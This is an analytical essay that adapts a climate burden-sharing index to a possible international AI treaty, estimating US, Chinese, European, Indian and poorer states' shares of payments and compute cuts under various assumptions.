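Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and the largest runs were approaching 10^27 at the start of 2026, which implies growth of just under fourfold a year, near the lower end of that range. Epoch AI and Stanford HAI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, by 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year. The chip stock may be a better guide to total compute, since the largest training run could grow faster than the others.

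Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* reports that half of all carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2021 came in the last 40 years. Steady growth of about 1.7 percent a year would produce that share.

| Share of the all-time total (%) | Latest year | Last two years | Last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, growing 1.7 percent a year | 2 | 3 | 5 |
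| Compute, growing 2.6-fold a year | 62 | 85 | 94 |
| Compute, growing 3.3-fold a year | 70 | 91 | 97 |
| Compute, growing 4-fold a year | 75 | 94 | 98 |
| Compute, growing 5-fold a year | 80 | 96 | 99 |

If frontier compute use grows fourfold a year, developers have used half of the all-time total in the past six months, whereas emitters took 40 years to produce half of all carbon dioxide emissions.

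The effect on a country's share is even smaller. Let *e* be the fraction of the total that came before the start date. Leaving that fraction out changes a country's share by *e* times the difference between its earlier and later shares. Suppose a country had 5 percent of frontier compute until the end of 2023 and 15 percent from 2024 to 2026. With fourfold growth, *e* is 1.6 percent, so counting everything back to Wiener gives the country 14.8 percent instead of 15. If responsibility has a weight of one half, the country's share of the burden changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 2.6-fold growth, it changes by about 0.3 points.

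Better algorithms strengthen this result. If they also triple what each operation achieves each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the latest year makes up 92 percent of the total.

### How different this is from climate

In the climate data, the start date can change which country ranks first. Liu and Zhang give cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1850, and subtracting their 1990 totals from their 2020 totals gives the emissions for those three decades.

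| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 1850 to 2020 | 1991 to 2020 | Part emitted after 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 417 | 168 | 40% |
| European Union | 288 | 103 | 36% |
| China | 238 | 194 | 82% |
| Germany | 92 | 26 | 28% |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 15 | 21% |

The United States has emitted 75 percent more than China since 1850, but China has emitted 16 percent more than the United States since 1990. Qatar, Turkmenistan and Bahrain lead Liu and Zhang's per-person ranking for 2020 if counting starts in 1990, while the United States, Estonia and Luxembourg lead it if counting starts in 1850, although the 1990 ranking also includes greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

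Including income reduces the effect of the start date but does not remove it. Beynon multiplies each country's cumulative emissions by its average income, a simpler formula than the GDR index. Moving the start date from 1900 to 1990 lowers the American share of the bill from 50.6 to 46.3 percent and the British share from 4.8 to 2.7 percent. China's share nearly doubles, from 5.1 to 9.1 percent.

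Climate negotiators therefore have good reason to fight over the start date, but AI negotiators who add up raw compute do not and could choose a convenient one. The start of 2024 would be convenient because it closely follows the Bletchley Declaration and excludes most of the years with incomplete chip records.

### Are latecomers more to blame?

Some developers began only after the warnings. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. DeepSeek started in China the same year. Neither company could claim ignorance of the risks for anything it has trained, whereas Google and OpenAI might be able to for at least some of their early work.

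In climate policy the same observation would count heavily against China, since 82 percent of its emissions came after 1990, the year of the climate panel's first report, compared with 40 percent of American emissions. Baer and colleagues do not assign extra responsibility for this.

For AI, the contrast between pioneers and latecomers almost disappears. Blame for a training run depends on what people knew when they did it, not on when their company was founded, and OpenAI's managers in 2025 were at least as well informed as DeepSeek's. If a pioneer's compute grew fourfold a year, about 98 percent of it came after 2023, compared with 100 percent for a company that started in 2024. That difference is too small to justify a separate rate for latecomers.

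Latecomers could argue that the pioneers did something worse by showing that the technology worked and starting the race. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their experiments used very little compute by present standards, so their contribution would not show up in an index based on compute, whatever its start date. But publishing research was normal scientific practice then, and few people foresaw what would follow, so the researchers have one of the better claims to excusable ignorance in AI.

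A latecomer may also add less danger per computing operation if its models only match what others can already do. That depends on how the models perform and how it releases them, which tests can measure directly. A government whose developers start in 2027 could not claim ignorance of the risks, particularly if it signed the Bletchley Declaration. It might still object that the rule is unfair, since the first countries trained models freely for a decade before anyone proposed assigning them a share of the burden.

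### When the date matters again

The result depends on adding up operations. An index that gave each year equal weight would be sensitive to the date, because small early totals would count as much as large recent ones. Suppose one country did all the world's frontier training from 2012 to 2019, 80 percent from 2020 to 2023 and 75 percent from 2024 to 2026, and a second country did the rest. The second country's share of responsibility would be:

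| Second country's share (%) | Start in 2012 | Start in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, growing 4-fold a year | 24.9 | 25 |
| Average of yearly shares | 10 | 25 |

A latecomer would want each year to be weighted equally and the count to start early, and a pioneer would want the opposite. The weighting would also matter to countries that led briefly. DeepMind, based in London, trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 with more compute than any other system in a survey that OpenAI published the next year. That compute would add very little to a raw total, but if years were weighted equally, it could give Britain a sizeable share of the responsibility for 2017.

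Weighting all years equally makes sense only for years in which there was a serious danger and governments knew of it, so the argument about ignorance applies here too. If states are responsible for failing to regulate, a state that neglected the problem for ten years does seem worse than one that neglected it for two. But equal weighting also counts 2012 as much as 2026. AlexNet, one of the most advanced systems of 2012, classified photographs and ran on two gaming chips, and no government neglected its duty by not regulating it. Equal weighting would be defensible from 2024 onwards.

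The date also matters more if danger grows much more slowly than compute. If danger rises with the fourth root of compute, training runs that grow fourfold each year become only 41 percent more dangerous each year. Starting the count in 2024 would then leave out 35 percent of the total, or about 16 percent if better algorithms also tripled the value of each operation every year.

The start date would matter most under a successful treaty, because the treaty would end the growth that makes old compute negligible. If countries froze frontier compute at its 2026 level, all earlier training would equal about one and a third years at that level, and after ten years it would make up 12 percent of total compute to date. If a strict treaty instead cut yearly compute to a hundredth of the 2026 level, past training would equal 133 years of permitted training, so most of the responsibility in the index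 would come from what countries did before they signed for the rest of the century.

Under such a treaty, moving the start date from 2024 to the day of signature would matter enormously, while moving it back to 1960 would still hardly matter. The countries with the most compute would prefer the day of signature. That date would also encourage their developers to fit in as many large training runs as possible before negotiations ended. Governments could prevent this by announcing now that any future agreement will count compute from the start of 2024. Developers would then know, before their next run, that it would add to their country's share of the burden.

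## What shares would the United States, China and poorer states carry?

In an AI version of the index, capacity is income above the development threshold, and responsibility is frontier compute counted in full. A country's share of the burden is the average of its percentage of total capacity and its percentage of total responsibility. The Climate Equity Reference Project, which took over the climate index, considers it suitable for "any monetized, global, climate-related effort". AI limits fall outside that description, so the index's creators have not endorsed anything like the figures below. The decimals make the arithmetic easy to follow and don't indicate precision.

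### Capacity today

The 2008 edition set the threshold at $7,500 in 2005 prices. American prices have risen by about 60 percent since 2005, so the threshold would be about $12,000 today. *Parameter Effects Reference*, the documentation for another climate-sharing tool, gives the $7,500 in 2010 prices instead, which would make it about $11,000 today.

The other inputs are average income at purchasing power parity, population and the Gini coefficient. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) announced the release of income and population data for 2025. The Gini coefficients are the World Bank's latest for each country, mostly from 2022 to 2024. Country groups follow the World Bank's income classes for 2024. The group figures are rougher than those for single countries because they add up the larger members individually but treat the small ones together.

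| | Population (millions) | Average income | Gini | Capacity per person | Capacity as a share of income | Share of world capacity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 | $90,000 | 0.418 | $78,000 | 87% | 20.0 |
| European Union | 451 | $65,500 | 0.30 | $53,500 | 82% | 18.1 |
| China | 1,405 | $29,400 | 0.360 | $17,900 | 61% | 18.8 |
| India | 1,464 | $11,700 | 0.255 | $2,000 | 17% | 2.2 |
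| Other high-income | 620 | $63,000 | varies | $51,000 | 81% | 23.8 |
| Other upper-middle-income | 1,430 | $23,500 | varies | $13,000 | 55% | 13.9 |
| Other lower-middle-income | 1,730 | $9,900 | varies | $2,400 | 25% | 3.2 |
| Low-income | 780 | $2,500 | varies | under $100 | under 4% | under 0.1 |

Under the log-normal formula, 85 percent of people in China are above the threshold, and they receive 95 percent of the country's income. Average capacity is therefore 0.954 × $29,370 − 0.847 × $12,000, or about $17,900.

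China's share of world capacity has more than tripled, from the 5.8 percent that Baer and colleagues projected for 2010 to 19 percent now. Their projections for 2020 imply 10 percent for China and 26 percent for the United States, whose share has now fallen to 20 percent. High-income countries together had 77 percent in the 2010 figures and have 62 percent now, even though Russia and several others have joined the group.

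Growth explains only part of this. China's share of world income rose from about 12 to 20 percent, which alone would have raised its capacity share to about 10 percent. The rest comes from the threshold, which exempted 70 percent of Chinese income in 2010 and now exempts 39 percent, close to the world average of 37. Some of the rise again comes from revised data, because later price surveys showed lower Chinese prices, and so higher Chinese incomes, than the survey used for the 2008 edition.

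EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper by economic advisers to India's prime minister, provides an independent check on these incomes. It puts average income in 2025 at 1.12 times the world average in China and 3.4 times the world average in the United States. The figures in the table imply 1.15 times and 3.5 times.

China could still object to the use of GDP, because Chinese households receive an unusually small part of it as income. If households received 60 percent of GDP in China and 70 percent everywhere else, measuring capacity by household income would lower China's share from 19 to about 14 percent and raise the American share to 23 percent.

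India's figure is less reliable than China's. The World Bank measures inequality in India by what households spend, and spending is more equal than income because rich people save a larger share of their income. A Gini coefficient of 0.37 instead of 0.255 would raise India's capacity by half, to 3.3 percent of the world total. The same change of method would matter much less for China. Its capacity would rise by only 4 percent if its coefficient were 0.465 instead of 0.360, because most Chinese people are above the threshold either way.

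The boundary between income classes also affects the results for poorer states. According to Our World in Data, lower-middle-income countries are now those with a national income per person of $1,176 to $4,635, converted at close to market exchange rates. Vietnam and the Philippines are near the top of that range. If both moved up a class, the lower-middle-income group's share of world capacity would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 percent.

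### Three measures of responsibility

No single measure of compute is good enough to settle a country's responsibility, so it makes sense to compare three:

| Share of responsibility (%) | Where chips ended up | Where known clusters stand | Developer's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 75 | 83 |
| China | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| European Union | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Other high-income | 13 | 5 | 0 |
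| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column uses Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of where chips acquired since 2022 ended up, with Europe at about 5 percent. The second uses MUFG's summary of the data on known clusters, with the European Union's share rounded up to 5 percent.

The third column assigns all frontier training compute to the United States and China, divided in the same ratio as the known clusters, 75 to 15. This is a bolder assumption, because Poleg finds nearly all of that compute in the two countries but gives no percentages.

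The zeros for everyone else are also a simplification. India, Malaysia and Brazil all have some AI chips, but neither source breaks down the remainder by country, so the table assigns all of it to high-income countries. Each percentage point of world compute that India actually has would add half a point to its share of the burden.

### The resulting shares

With equal weights, the three measures give these ranges:

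| | Share of the burden (%) | Burden per person (world average = 1) | Burden relative to income (1 = proportional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46–52 | 11–12 | 3.1–3.5 |
| European Union | 9–12 | 1.6–2.1 | 0.6–0.8 |
| China | 14–18 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.7–0.9 |
| India | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Other high-income | 12–18 | 1.6–2.4 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Other upper-middle-income | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other lower-middle-income | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
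| Low-income | under 0.1 | under 0.01 | under 0.1 |

The last column divides each share of the burden by the corresponding share of world income. A value of 1 means a country carries what it would if every country contributed the same percentage of GDP. The United States carries more than three times that amount. No other country or group in the table carries more than its proportional amount, because American responsibility makes up so much of the total.

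Under the climate index, Baer and colleagues projected that a programme costing 1 percent of gross world product in 2020 would require payments of 1.51 percent of GDP from the United States, 0.73 percent from China and 0.19 percent from India. On the same scale, the AI version would roughly double the American rate, leave China's unchanged or raise it slightly, and lower India's.

The average American would carry about 12 times as much of the burden as the average Chinese person, compared with about 26 times in the climate index for 2010. American compute is more dominant than American emissions ever were, which widens the gap, but rising Chinese incomes have narrowed it by more.

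India and the poorer states together have 48 percent of the world's people but would carry less than 3 percent of the burden. Almost all of that share comes from people above the threshold in a few large countries. Egypt and Vietnam together have 13 percent of the people in the lower-middle-income group (excluding India) but more than 40 percent of its capacity. The low-income countries' share is too small to estimate usefully, and collecting it would hardly be worth a treaty body's time.

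### Changing one choice at a time

The main case in this table uses equal weights, the $12,000 threshold, purchasing power parity and the estimate of where chips ended up. Every other row changes one of those choices. "Poorer states" here means low- and lower-middle-income countries, excluding India.

| Share of the burden (%) | United States | European Union | China | India | Poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
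| Main case | 46.0 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Capacity weight 0.3 | 56.4 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Capacity weight 0.7 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Threshold $8,000 | 45.1 | 10.9 | 14.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Threshold $16,000 | 46.8 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Market exchange rates | 51.7 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Compute by owner | at least 45.5 | unknown | 11.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Compute by known cluster | 47.5 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
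| Compute by developer's home | 51.7 | 9.1 | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The weights matter most for the United States, whose share moves by 21 points across the range tested. The same change in the weight on capacity moved the American share in the climate index by about 2 points. A country's sensitivity to the weights depends on the gap between its percentages of responsibility and capacity. The United States has 72 percent of responsibility and 20 percent of capacity, so moving a tenth of the total weight from responsibility to capacity lowers its burden by 5.2 points.

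The gap between responsibility and capacity is much smaller for China. If compute counts toward the developer's home country, China has about 17 percent of responsibility and 19 percent of capacity, so the weights hardly affect its share. A Chinese negotiator could therefore concentrate on how to count compute and leave the weights to others.

The choice of compute measure changes China's share most, from 11.9 to 17.7 percent of the burden. The low figure comes from counting chips by owner, which leaves out much of the hardware that Chinese developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also puts a significant minority of chips under "Other", so it can't give complete shares for the remaining countries. The five largest American owners alone have 71 percent of the total.

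The gap between China's share of compute and its share of capacity may widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. If China's share of compute fell to 5 percent while its share of capacity rose to 21 percent, its burden would be 13 percent, slightly less than today. Most of that burden would come from China's income and little from its compute.

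Purchasing power parity is the right way to decide who is poor, but a treaty body would buy equipment and pay inspectors at market exchange rates. The test in the table therefore keeps the threshold at purchasing power parity but converts each country's capacity at market rates. A dollar of Chinese income measured at purchasing power parity is worth about 47 cents at market rates, and a dollar of Indian income about 22 cents.

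As a result, China's share of capacity falls to 14 percent and the American share rises to 31 percent. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which compares price levels around the world, found a similar shift in total output. At market exchange rates, high prices raised high-income countries' share of world GDP by nearly 16 percentage points.

Purchasing power parity better measures what people give up at home, since a Chinese taxpayer gives up goods at Chinese prices. But a government that has to pay in dollars must find more than twice as much local purchasing power for each dollar as it would at the parity rate. Market rates therefore seem better for a bill in hard currency, and purchasing power parity for contributions that a country can make at home, such as its own inspectors.

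In the climate index, changing the income threshold affected China's share more than changing any other setting tested. It now moves China's share by only one point. *Parameter Effects Reference* explains that, in general, a threshold matters most where many people have incomes close to it. This was true of China in 2005 and is now true of India, where average income is almost exactly at the threshold. India's share more than triples as the threshold falls from $16,000 to $8,000.

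India's burden will also grow even if the rules stay the same. EAC-PM reports that the International Monetary Fund expects India's share of world GDP to rise from 8.5 percent in 2025 to 9.7 percent in 2030. If average Indian income grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, capacity per person would more than double in five years, from about $2,000 to $4,200. India's share would still be small, but China's share of world capacity rose from 5.8 to 19 percent in a similar way, so India's negotiators should consider the trend as well as the starting figure.

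All these tests assume that danger is proportional to compute. If danger rose only with the square root of each country's compute, the American share of responsibility would fall from 72 to about 49 percent and China's would rise from 10 to 18 percent. With equal weights, the United States would then carry 34 percent of the burden and China 18 percent. This change is larger than most of those in the table, and nobody has the data to rule out the square-root relationship.

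### Adding or multiplying

Switching from the 2007 formula to the 2008 one barely changed most countries' shares of the climate burden, but the two formulas give very different results with AI data. The table shows the results of both formulas when responsibility is based on the developer's home country. Only the United States and China have any responsibility under this measure.

| Share of the burden (%) | Added (2008 formula) | Multiplied (2007 formula) |
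|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.7 | 66.4 |
| China | 17.7 | 33.6 |
| European Union | 9.1 | 0 |
| Other high-income | 11.9 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 9.7 | 0 |

The multiplied formula exempts every country without frontier compute, so the United States and China carry the whole burden, and China's share is almost double what it is under the added formula. The slightly different weights in the two formulas don't explain the increase, because China's share would be 18.0 percent if the added formula used the 2007 weights.

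Switzerland, for example, has about 0.62 percent of world capacity. Under the added formula it would carry half that percentage of the burden, 0.31 percent, and under the multiplied formula it would carry none. But if Swiss developers accounted for just 0.01 percent of the world's frontier compute, the country's share under the multiplied formula would rise to 0.22 percent, and at 0.1 percent of compute it would reach 0.56 percent. Under the added formula, growth to 0.1 percent of compute would raise its share only from 0.31 to 0.36 percent.

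The multiplied formula would therefore impose the largest burden for a country's first small project, which is likely to add the least danger. A government could also greatly reduce its burden by ensuring that a modest national model officially belonged to a company based in another country.

The multiplied formula also makes a group of countries' score depend too much on whether they are scored together or separately. Suppose French developers had 1 percent of the world's frontier compute and the rest of the European Union had none. The formula would give the European Union a score of 5.7 if negotiators treated it as one country, but 1.8 if they scored its members separately, since only France would count. With climate data, the same choice changed the European share by about 1 percent of its value.

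For these reasons the additive formula is the better one for AI, but its consequences are disputable. Under it, rich countries outside the United States and China would carry about a fifth of the burden even if their developers have trained no frontier models. A Swiss government could object that it did nothing to create the danger. The reply is the usual argument for a capacity term, that Switzerland shares the danger and can afford to help reduce it. Negotiators who find this too harsh could lower the Swiss share gradually by giving capacity a smaller weight, whereas multiplying the terms would remove that share altogether.

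### What survives a change of settings

With the added formula, the United States carries the largest share, from about 34 to 68 percent, under every combination of weights, thresholds, exchange rates and compute measures tested. China could overtake it only if capacity had nearly all the weight. At the $8,000 threshold, where China's capacity is slightly larger than that of the United States, capacity's weight would have to exceed 98 percent.

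Poorer states and India would together carry at most about 6 percent of the burden under any of those combinations, unless they built far more compute than they have now. Their share would stay small whether or not negotiators accepted compute as a measure of danger, because they have little capacity and even less frontier compute.

China's share is much less certain, ranging from about 7 to 19 percent across the same combinations. Its rank also depends on the settings. China carries more than the European Union in the main case (14.4 against 11.6 percent) but less at market exchange rates (11.9 against 12.9 percent). The multiplied formula would raise China's share to 34 percent. The two decisions that matter most to China are whether to add or multiply and how to count its compute. The United States has the most to gain or lose from the choice of weights.

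## What would those shares mean as payments and as cuts in compute?

A country's share of the burden becomes an obligation only when negotiators multiply it by a total, in dollars or in compute. Most governments could afford the payments that the AI version of the index would assign them. Applied to compute, the index would cut China's compute by a larger proportion than the United States' and give many other countries limits below zero.

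### A bill of $10 billion a year

No organisation appears to have published a full budget for what an agreement might pay for, including safety research, inspections and wider access to AI. The best figures are for access. The United Nations report on AI financing suggests a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion, spent over two to four years, to help countries out of the lowest tier of AI capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres has since made $3 billion the target, according to UN News (2026), and said this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. As of July 2026, he had not yet presented his recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

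That sum would not pay for a basic chatbot service for a billion people. The service could need about 420,000 H100 chips at busy times, which would cost about $13 billion at 2025 prices, or $2.6 billion a year if they last five years. A budget of $3 billion a year is therefore more realistic. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a precedent, having paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year.

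The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of roughly $500 million a year. Suppose AI inspections cost four times as much, or $2 billion, and governments add $5 billion for safety research. Both figures are assumptions, and they bring the bill to a round $10 billion.

| | Payment, main case ($ million) | Per person | Payment, market exchange rates ($ million) |
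|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,600 | $13.50 | 5,170 |
| European Union | 1,160 | $2.60 | 1,290 |
| China | 1,440 | $1.00 | 1,190 |
| India | 110 | $0.08 | 40 |
| Poorer states | 160 | $0.06 | 60 |
| All others | 2,530 | $1.20 | 2,250 |

The last column is the better guide to what each country would pay in hard currency. These payments are small compared with what the two leading countries invest in AI. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The American payment would equal 1.8 percent of US private investment, and the Chinese payment 9.6 percent of China's. The comparison overstates the burden on China, because private investment excludes state funding and much of what established companies spend on their own data centres.

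### A bill of 1 percent of world output

A much larger bill may be justified. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he models, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Jones does not estimate what prevention would cost, and his result depends on how well the spending works.

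One percent of world output is also the figure Baer and colleagues used for the climate bill. At purchasing power parity, it would now be about $2.1 trillion, of which the United States would owe about $970 billion, or 3.1 percent of its GDP. That is about as much as the whole world's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI describes as approaching $1 trillion a year. At market exchange rates, 1 percent of world output would be about $1.2 trillion, and the United States would owe about $600 billion, a smaller payment but a larger share of the total.

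Baer and colleagues argued that rich countries could afford sums like these. They calculated that a bill of 2 percent of GDP would delay the doubling of incomes by only one year in a country growing at 2 percent. By the same reasoning, a bill of 3.1 percent would delay the doubling of American incomes by about a year and a half. That bill is also close to what the United States spends on its armed forces. It would be harder to find useful ways to spend $2.1 trillion a year on AI safety, a field with few trained researchers.

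### From shares to limits

Baer and colleagues turned shares into national emission limits in three steps. They projected what each country would emit without an agreement, subtracted the permitted world total to find the global cut, and divided that cut according to the index. A country's limit is therefore

limit = baseline − index share × global cut

Before dividing the cut, the Greenhouse Development Rights framework set aside "no-regrets" reductions, such as energy savings that pay for themselves. Rich countries had to make all of their own no-regrets reductions, and developing countries half of theirs. There is little to set aside in AI, because a company that finds a way to save compute usually uses the saved compute for more training.

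Suppose again that the world would use 100 units of compute next year and that a treaty allows 60. The table divides this 100-unit baseline according to where chips ended up and uses the main-case shares.

| | Baseline | Index share (%) | Cut | Limit | Part of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 46.0 | 18.4 | 53.6 | 26% |
| China | 10 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 58% |
| European Union | 5 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 93% |
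| Other high-income | 13 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 57% |
| Everyone else | 0 | 9.7 | 3.9 | −3.9 | – |

The United States has by far the most compute and would lose the smallest proportion of it. American developers would have about 7 times as much compute as Chinese ones without the treaty and nearly 13 times as much with it.

The limit in the last row could be negative only because of the zero baseline, which is a simplification. To check this with rounder figures, suppose the United States has 75 units and China 15, as in Epoch AI's data on known clusters, while other rich countries have 8 and everyone else has 2.

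| | Baseline | Index share (%) | Cut | Limit | Part of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 48 | 19.2 | 55.8 | 26% |
| China | 15 | 16 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 43% |
| Other rich countries | 8 | 28 | 11.2 | −3.2 | 140% |
| Everyone else | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 160% |

The pattern is the same. The United States would lose about a quarter of its compute, China would lose over two-fifths, and all the others would have to give up more compute than they have.

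### Why the United States gets off lightly

Let *s* be a country's index share and *b* its share of the world baseline *B*, and let *K* be the global cut. The country loses *sK* out of *bB*, so the proportion it loses is

(*s*/*b*) × (*K*/*B*)

The second bracket is the average cut, which is 40 percent in this example. A country's percentage cut is therefore larger than average only if its index share exceeds its baseline share. Its limit falls below zero if *s*/*b* is greater than *B*/*K*, which is 2.5 here.

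The United States was well above that line in the climate index. The table compares that index with the AI version, using the 2007 edition's figures for cumulative emissions from 1990 to 2005 as a stand-in for climate baselines.

| | Share of emissions (%) | Climate index share (%) | Ratio | Share of compute (%) | AI index share (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.7 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 72 | 46.0 | 0.6 |
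| European Union | 17.8 | 26.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| China | 13.8 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 14.4 | 1.4 |

The United States and China have changed places because compute is much more concentrated than income. For greenhouse gases, the United States had a larger share of the world's capacity than of its emissions, so counting capacity raised the American cut. For AI, it has 72 percent of the compute but only 20 percent of the capacity, so counting capacity lowers the American cut.

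Changing the weights cannot reverse this. If the same compute figures determine both responsibility and the baseline, a country's index share is a weighted average of its shares of compute and capacity, so it exceeds the compute share only if the capacity share does. Even an index based entirely on responsibility would cut every country by the same 40 percent. The United States could face an above-average cut only if negotiators measured responsibility differently, such as by testing how dangerous each country's models are.

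Stricter treaties make the result worse. If the treaty in the round-number example allowed 20 units instead of 60, the American limit would be 36.6 units, nearly twice the permitted world total. Under a complete ban, the American limit would be 27 units, and the rest of the world, including China, would have to pay the United States to give up those 27 units.

### How the climate framework handled limits below zero

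The climate framework included negative limits by design. Baer and colleagues projected that the European Union's limit would fall below zero around 2022. Its share of the global cut would be about 850 million tonnes of carbon in 2020 and almost 1.6 billion in 2030, more than it would emit. They gave rich countries a "dual obligation" to cut quickly at home and to pay for further cuts abroad, either by buying permits or through an international fund. Even if the European Union cut its own emissions by 6 percent a year, it would have to meet most of its obligation abroad.

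The payments would go to countries such as India, whose own obligation was only about 45 million tonnes in 2020. India could meet that at home and then make much larger cuts paid for by other countries. Not building a coal plant in India helps the climate as much as closing one in Germany, and India gets clean electricity instead.

Baer and colleagues also saw that rich countries might abuse the arrangement by buying all their cuts abroad. A country that did so would put off rebuilding its own cities and power systems, and might default once permits became scarce. Some sellers might also raise money by depriving politically weak communities of energy. Baer and colleagues therefore thought a rule might be needed to make rich countries cut emissions at home at least as fast as the world as a whole.

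### Would paying others to forgo training work?

Someone would have to pay for such cuts in AI too, or total compute would exceed the cap. In the round-number example, the American and Chinese limits add up to 64.4 units, 4.4 more than the treaty allows. The excess disappears only if the countries with negative limits stop all their own computing and pay for another 4.4 units of cuts in the United States and China.

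Bornstein and Bedi's model of a permit market gives a price for those cuts. In the model, reducing use by 40 percent requires a permit price of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the running cost, for values of *k* between 0 and 1. One unit is 1 percent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 billion chip-hours a year. At a running cost of $2 per chip-hour, a forgone unit would be worth $2 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

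If low- and middle-income countries other than China kept using their own 2 units, they would have to pay $6 billion to $17 billion a year for 3.2 units of cuts elsewhere. That is at least twice the $3 billion budgeted for their access to AI. The money would go mainly to American companies. A permit market like the one Christoph proposes could handle the transactions, but it would not make them fairer if governments started from these limits.

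Even rich countries would get poor value from such payments. Cancelling a training run leaves behind nothing comparable to a solar plant, and the company keeps its chips and engineers, so it could carry out the run a year later. A buyer would also struggle to tell whether the company had ever intended to do it. Carbon markets have had the same trouble with cuts that would have happened anyway, but a power station is easier to observe than a company's training plans. Nearly all the sellers would be in two countries, so they could charge far more than the model's price. Worst of all, developers could earn money by threatening to build dangerous systems.

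It makes more sense for leading AI countries to compensate states such as India and the Gulf states than to charge them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states give up nuclear weapons and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Leading AI countries could similarly offer India or the Gulf states access to approved models in return for not starting frontier programmes. The index would never produce that bargain, because under it those states owe payments.

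### Baselines that reward exaggeration

The limits also depend on forecasts that governments have an incentive to inflate. Baer and colleagues expected "plenty of gaming" over climate baselines. If a country adds *x* units to its forecast and the cap stays the same, the global cut grows by *x*. The country bears only its index share, *s*, of that increase, so its limit rises by (1 − *s*)*x*. The United States would gain 5.4 units by announcing 10 units of data centres that it never meant to build. China would gain 8.6 units the same way, and India 9.9.

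Honest forecasts can differ almost as much. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of world compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from around 11 percent now to around 15 percent in 2031. With the main-case index share, raising China's baseline from 10 units to 15 would more than double its limit, from 4.2 units to 9.2.

China's incentive to hide smuggled chips would depend on whether the burden is money or a cut in compute. If it is money, every declared chip raises China's bill. If it is compute, each extra unit of declared chips adds one unit to China's baseline but only 0.2 units to its cut, because responsibility has a weight of one half and the world is cutting 40 percent. China would then do better to declare the chips, and might even have reason to declare more than it has.

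### Exempting states with little compute

The simplest fix is to exempt states below some level of compute and divide the cut among the rest. In the round-number example, if only the United States, China and the other rich countries have to cut, the exempt states keep their 2 units. But the other rich countries' limit falls further below zero, from −3.2 to −4.2, because they take on part of the exempt states' cut.

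Exempting the other rich countries as well removes the negative limits. The United States and China then divide the cut in the ratio of their index shares, 48 to 16. The United States loses 30 of its 75 units, or 40%, and China loses 10 of its 15, or two-thirds. China still loses a larger share of its compute because its capacity is nearly as large as that of the United States and its compute is much smaller.

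An exemption would also need regular revision. If the exemption level were a fixed number of chips and a state's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, a state with a tenth of that number would reach it in about two and a half years. Companies might also move their data centres to exempt states, unless the treaty counted compute against the developer's home country.

### Larger percentage cuts for richer countries

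Another fix comes from a European Commission proposal for dividing climate targets among its member states. Each state would cut its emissions by a percentage of its own baseline, and the percentage would rise with average income. Baer and colleagues applied the same pattern to other countries and found cuts of about 2 percent for India, 4 percent for China and 31 percent for the United States. They thought the proposal too complex and ad hoc for a global agreement, but its approach reasonable.

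If percentage cuts were simply proportional to today's average incomes, the round example would give these limits:

| | Baseline | Part lost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 47% | 40.1 |
| China | 15 | 15% | 12.7 |
| Other rich countries | 8 | 33% | 5.4 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 7% | 1.9 |

No limit is negative, and the United States takes a larger cut than average. Its lead over China shrinks from 5:1 to about 3:1. The method works only for moderate caps, since the American limit would fall below zero if the world had to cut more than about 86 units. It also doesn't account for how dangerous each country's models are, which was the reason for including responsibility.

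### Using the index only for money

The best fix is to use the index to divide the payments and set compute limits by a different rule, such as a uniform cap on the size of training runs or an equal percentage cut. A payment can be small but not negative, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of anyone's compute.

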